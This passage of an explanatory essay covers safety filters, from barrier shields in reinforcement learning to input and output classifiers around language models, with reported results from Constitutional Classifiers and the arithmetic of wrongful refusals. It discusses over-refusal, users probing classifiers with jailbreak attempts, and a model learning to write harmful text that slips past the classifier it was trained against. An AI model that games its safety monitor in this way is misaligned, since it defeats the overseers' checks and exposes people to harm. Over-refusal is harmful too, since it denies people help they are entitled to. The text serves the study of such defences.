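The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. Suppose the filter reduces any command above 1 to 1, and the penalty is w times the squared correction. The penalty is then 0.25w for a command of 1.5 and 4w for a command of 3, which encourages smaller commands. With the random-action algorithm, the penalty improved results substantially on the pendulum and quadrotor and slightly in the building. It slightly worsened navigation, where the best route runs close to the obstacles. With the single-action algorithm, a large w could also make the pendulum policy much worse.

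When the learner calculates gradients through the filter, a penalty on the reward alone doesn't restore the missing gradient. One alternative adds the squared correction directly to the training loss, which can move an unsafe command to the edge of the permitted range but no further. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second network to predict all future corrections, which can also move commands further inside the range.

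Both remedies improved the single-action algorithm on all four tasks. On each task, the better remedy did at least as well as the penalised environment approach, but calculating slopes through the filter took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The comparison uses the best of four penalty weights for each method, so a developer who has to guess the weight may do worse.

### Policies that depend on their filter

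Alshiekh and colleagues recognised in 2017 that a policy might never learn to avoid the actions its shield replaces. If the learner credits an unsafe action with the reward from its safe replacement, the unsafe action may look as good as any other. Punishing unsafe choices helps, but doesn't guarantee that they disappear from the final policy. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that in both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

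Yang and colleagues measured this dependence using a task in which a point must reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. They trained policies with a barrier filter, with a penalty for unsafe requests, with both, and with neither. The table gives the share of 1,000 random test layouts in which each policy succeeded.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
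| No filter or penalty | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

With the filter off, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than the policy trained without one. Adding the penalty largely fixed this, but turning the filter off still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. Most of the benefit without a filter seems to come from the penalty, since the penalty alone gave 91.9%. The filter prevented collisions during training and sped up learning.

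Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot with both, then ran it without a filter because noisy sensing and limited computing power make one hard to run on such a robot. It avoided obstacles and climbed steps 0.3 metres high that a conventionally trained policy had failed to climb. These were demonstrations without a measured failure rate, and the method offers no guarantee once the filter is removed.

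The table also illustrates the concern of Anisimov and colleagues that a filter can hide a policy's loss of safe behaviour. The two policies trained behind the filter differ by 0.2 percentage points with it on and by 54 with it off. An operator who counted only collisions with the filter on might not notice one policy turning into the other over months of further learning.

Recording the policy's outputs as well as the machine's actions would expose such a change. More or larger corrections by the filter are a warning, even when nothing has gone wrong. Engineers can also test each updated policy in simulation with the filter off. This test would check the certificate of a policy whose weights stay in a certified region, and it is the only evidence that an uncertified policy behaves safely without the filter.

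When a filter is imperfect, how often unsafe actions are executed still depends on the policy. Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of unsafe requests, whatever the policy. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe, one in a million is both unsafe and executed. If further learning makes one request in ten unsafe, that figure rises to one in 10,000.

### Classifiers that screen text

Developers also put filters around language models. An input classifier scores the user's request, and an output classifier scores the reply, often while the model is still generating it. If a score exceeds a threshold, the system refuses or stops the reply. The classifiers are trained models, so their protection is statistical, like that of the neural filter in the car experiment.

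Anthropic described one such system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Its developers listed kinds of permitted and forbidden content, used language models to generate many examples of each, and trained classifiers on them. In the company's test of 10,000 artificial attempts to obtain forbidden help, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. An earlier version was harder to defeat but refused too many harmless requests.

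The company's follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reduced both unnecessary refusals and computation. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computation. Some of the screening uses internal activations that the language model has already computed. Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic and a fortyfold reduction in computation compared with running a single large classifier on every exchange.

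The two-stage filter saves compute because the second stage rarely runs. If the first check uses 1% as much compute as the model's reply, and the second uses 50% but examines only one exchange in 50, the two checks together use an average of 2% as much compute as the reply.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) is a reasoning model that reads a written policy each time it judges a text, so a developer can change the rules without retraining it. OpenAI cautioned that this approach takes more time and computation, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate. It also said safety reasoning had accounted for as much as 16% of total computation in some of its recent launches.

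Even if a filter rarely stops harmless conversations, its wrongful refusals can outnumber its correct ones, because few people ask for dangerous help. Suppose users seek such help in 100 of a million conversations, and the filter stops 95 of them. If it also stops 0.05% of the harmless conversations, that adds about 500 refusals, so roughly five in six refusals are mistakes. Lowering the filter's threshold would catch more of the remaining five dangerous conversations but stop more harmless ones. These proportions depend on what users ask, so a rate measured among the general public may not apply to a laboratory whose staff ask about pathogens every day.

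### Why harmful text is hard to specify

Position relative to the wall is a single number, so an accurate sensor can show whether the limit has been crossed and how much room is left. Nobody has a comparable measurement for harm. Changing one word in a reply can reverse its consequences, and very different texts can give the same dangerous instructions.

The same reply can also be harmless or harmful depending on who reads it and why. A description of how a poison works may help a doctor treat a patient or help someone poison another person. This is one reason to judge a reply together with the conversation before it, as Anthropic's newer system does. The classifier still has no access to the reader's intentions or to what happens after the reply leaves the system, and it has no equation for predicting the outcome like the one that predicts where the cart will be after the next command.

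Developers therefore define harm through written rules and labelled examples. People can disagree about borderline cases, and new subjects appear that neither covers. A proof that the classifier matches its labels on a fixed set of texts would not show that those labels are right or that they apply to the next text. Determined users also search for the classifier's mistakes, whereas the wall does not move in response to the filter.

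Text is easier to filter than motion in one respect, because a system can nearly always stop writing and has no momentum to carry it further. But refusing to answer isn't always safe, since someone asking what to do about a poisoned child needs an answer.

Training a language model behind a classifier can cause the same problems as training a robot behind a barrier. If the system replaces every flagged reply with a standard refusal, the model may get no signal about which part of its reply was harmful. If training instead penalises flagged replies, the model may learn to write whatever passes the classifier, including harmful text the classifier fails to flag. This is the over-optimisation that KL penalties are meant to limit, with the classifier as the imperfect reward. Developers can check for it by having people, or a classifier not used in training, judge the model's unfiltered replies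 after each update.
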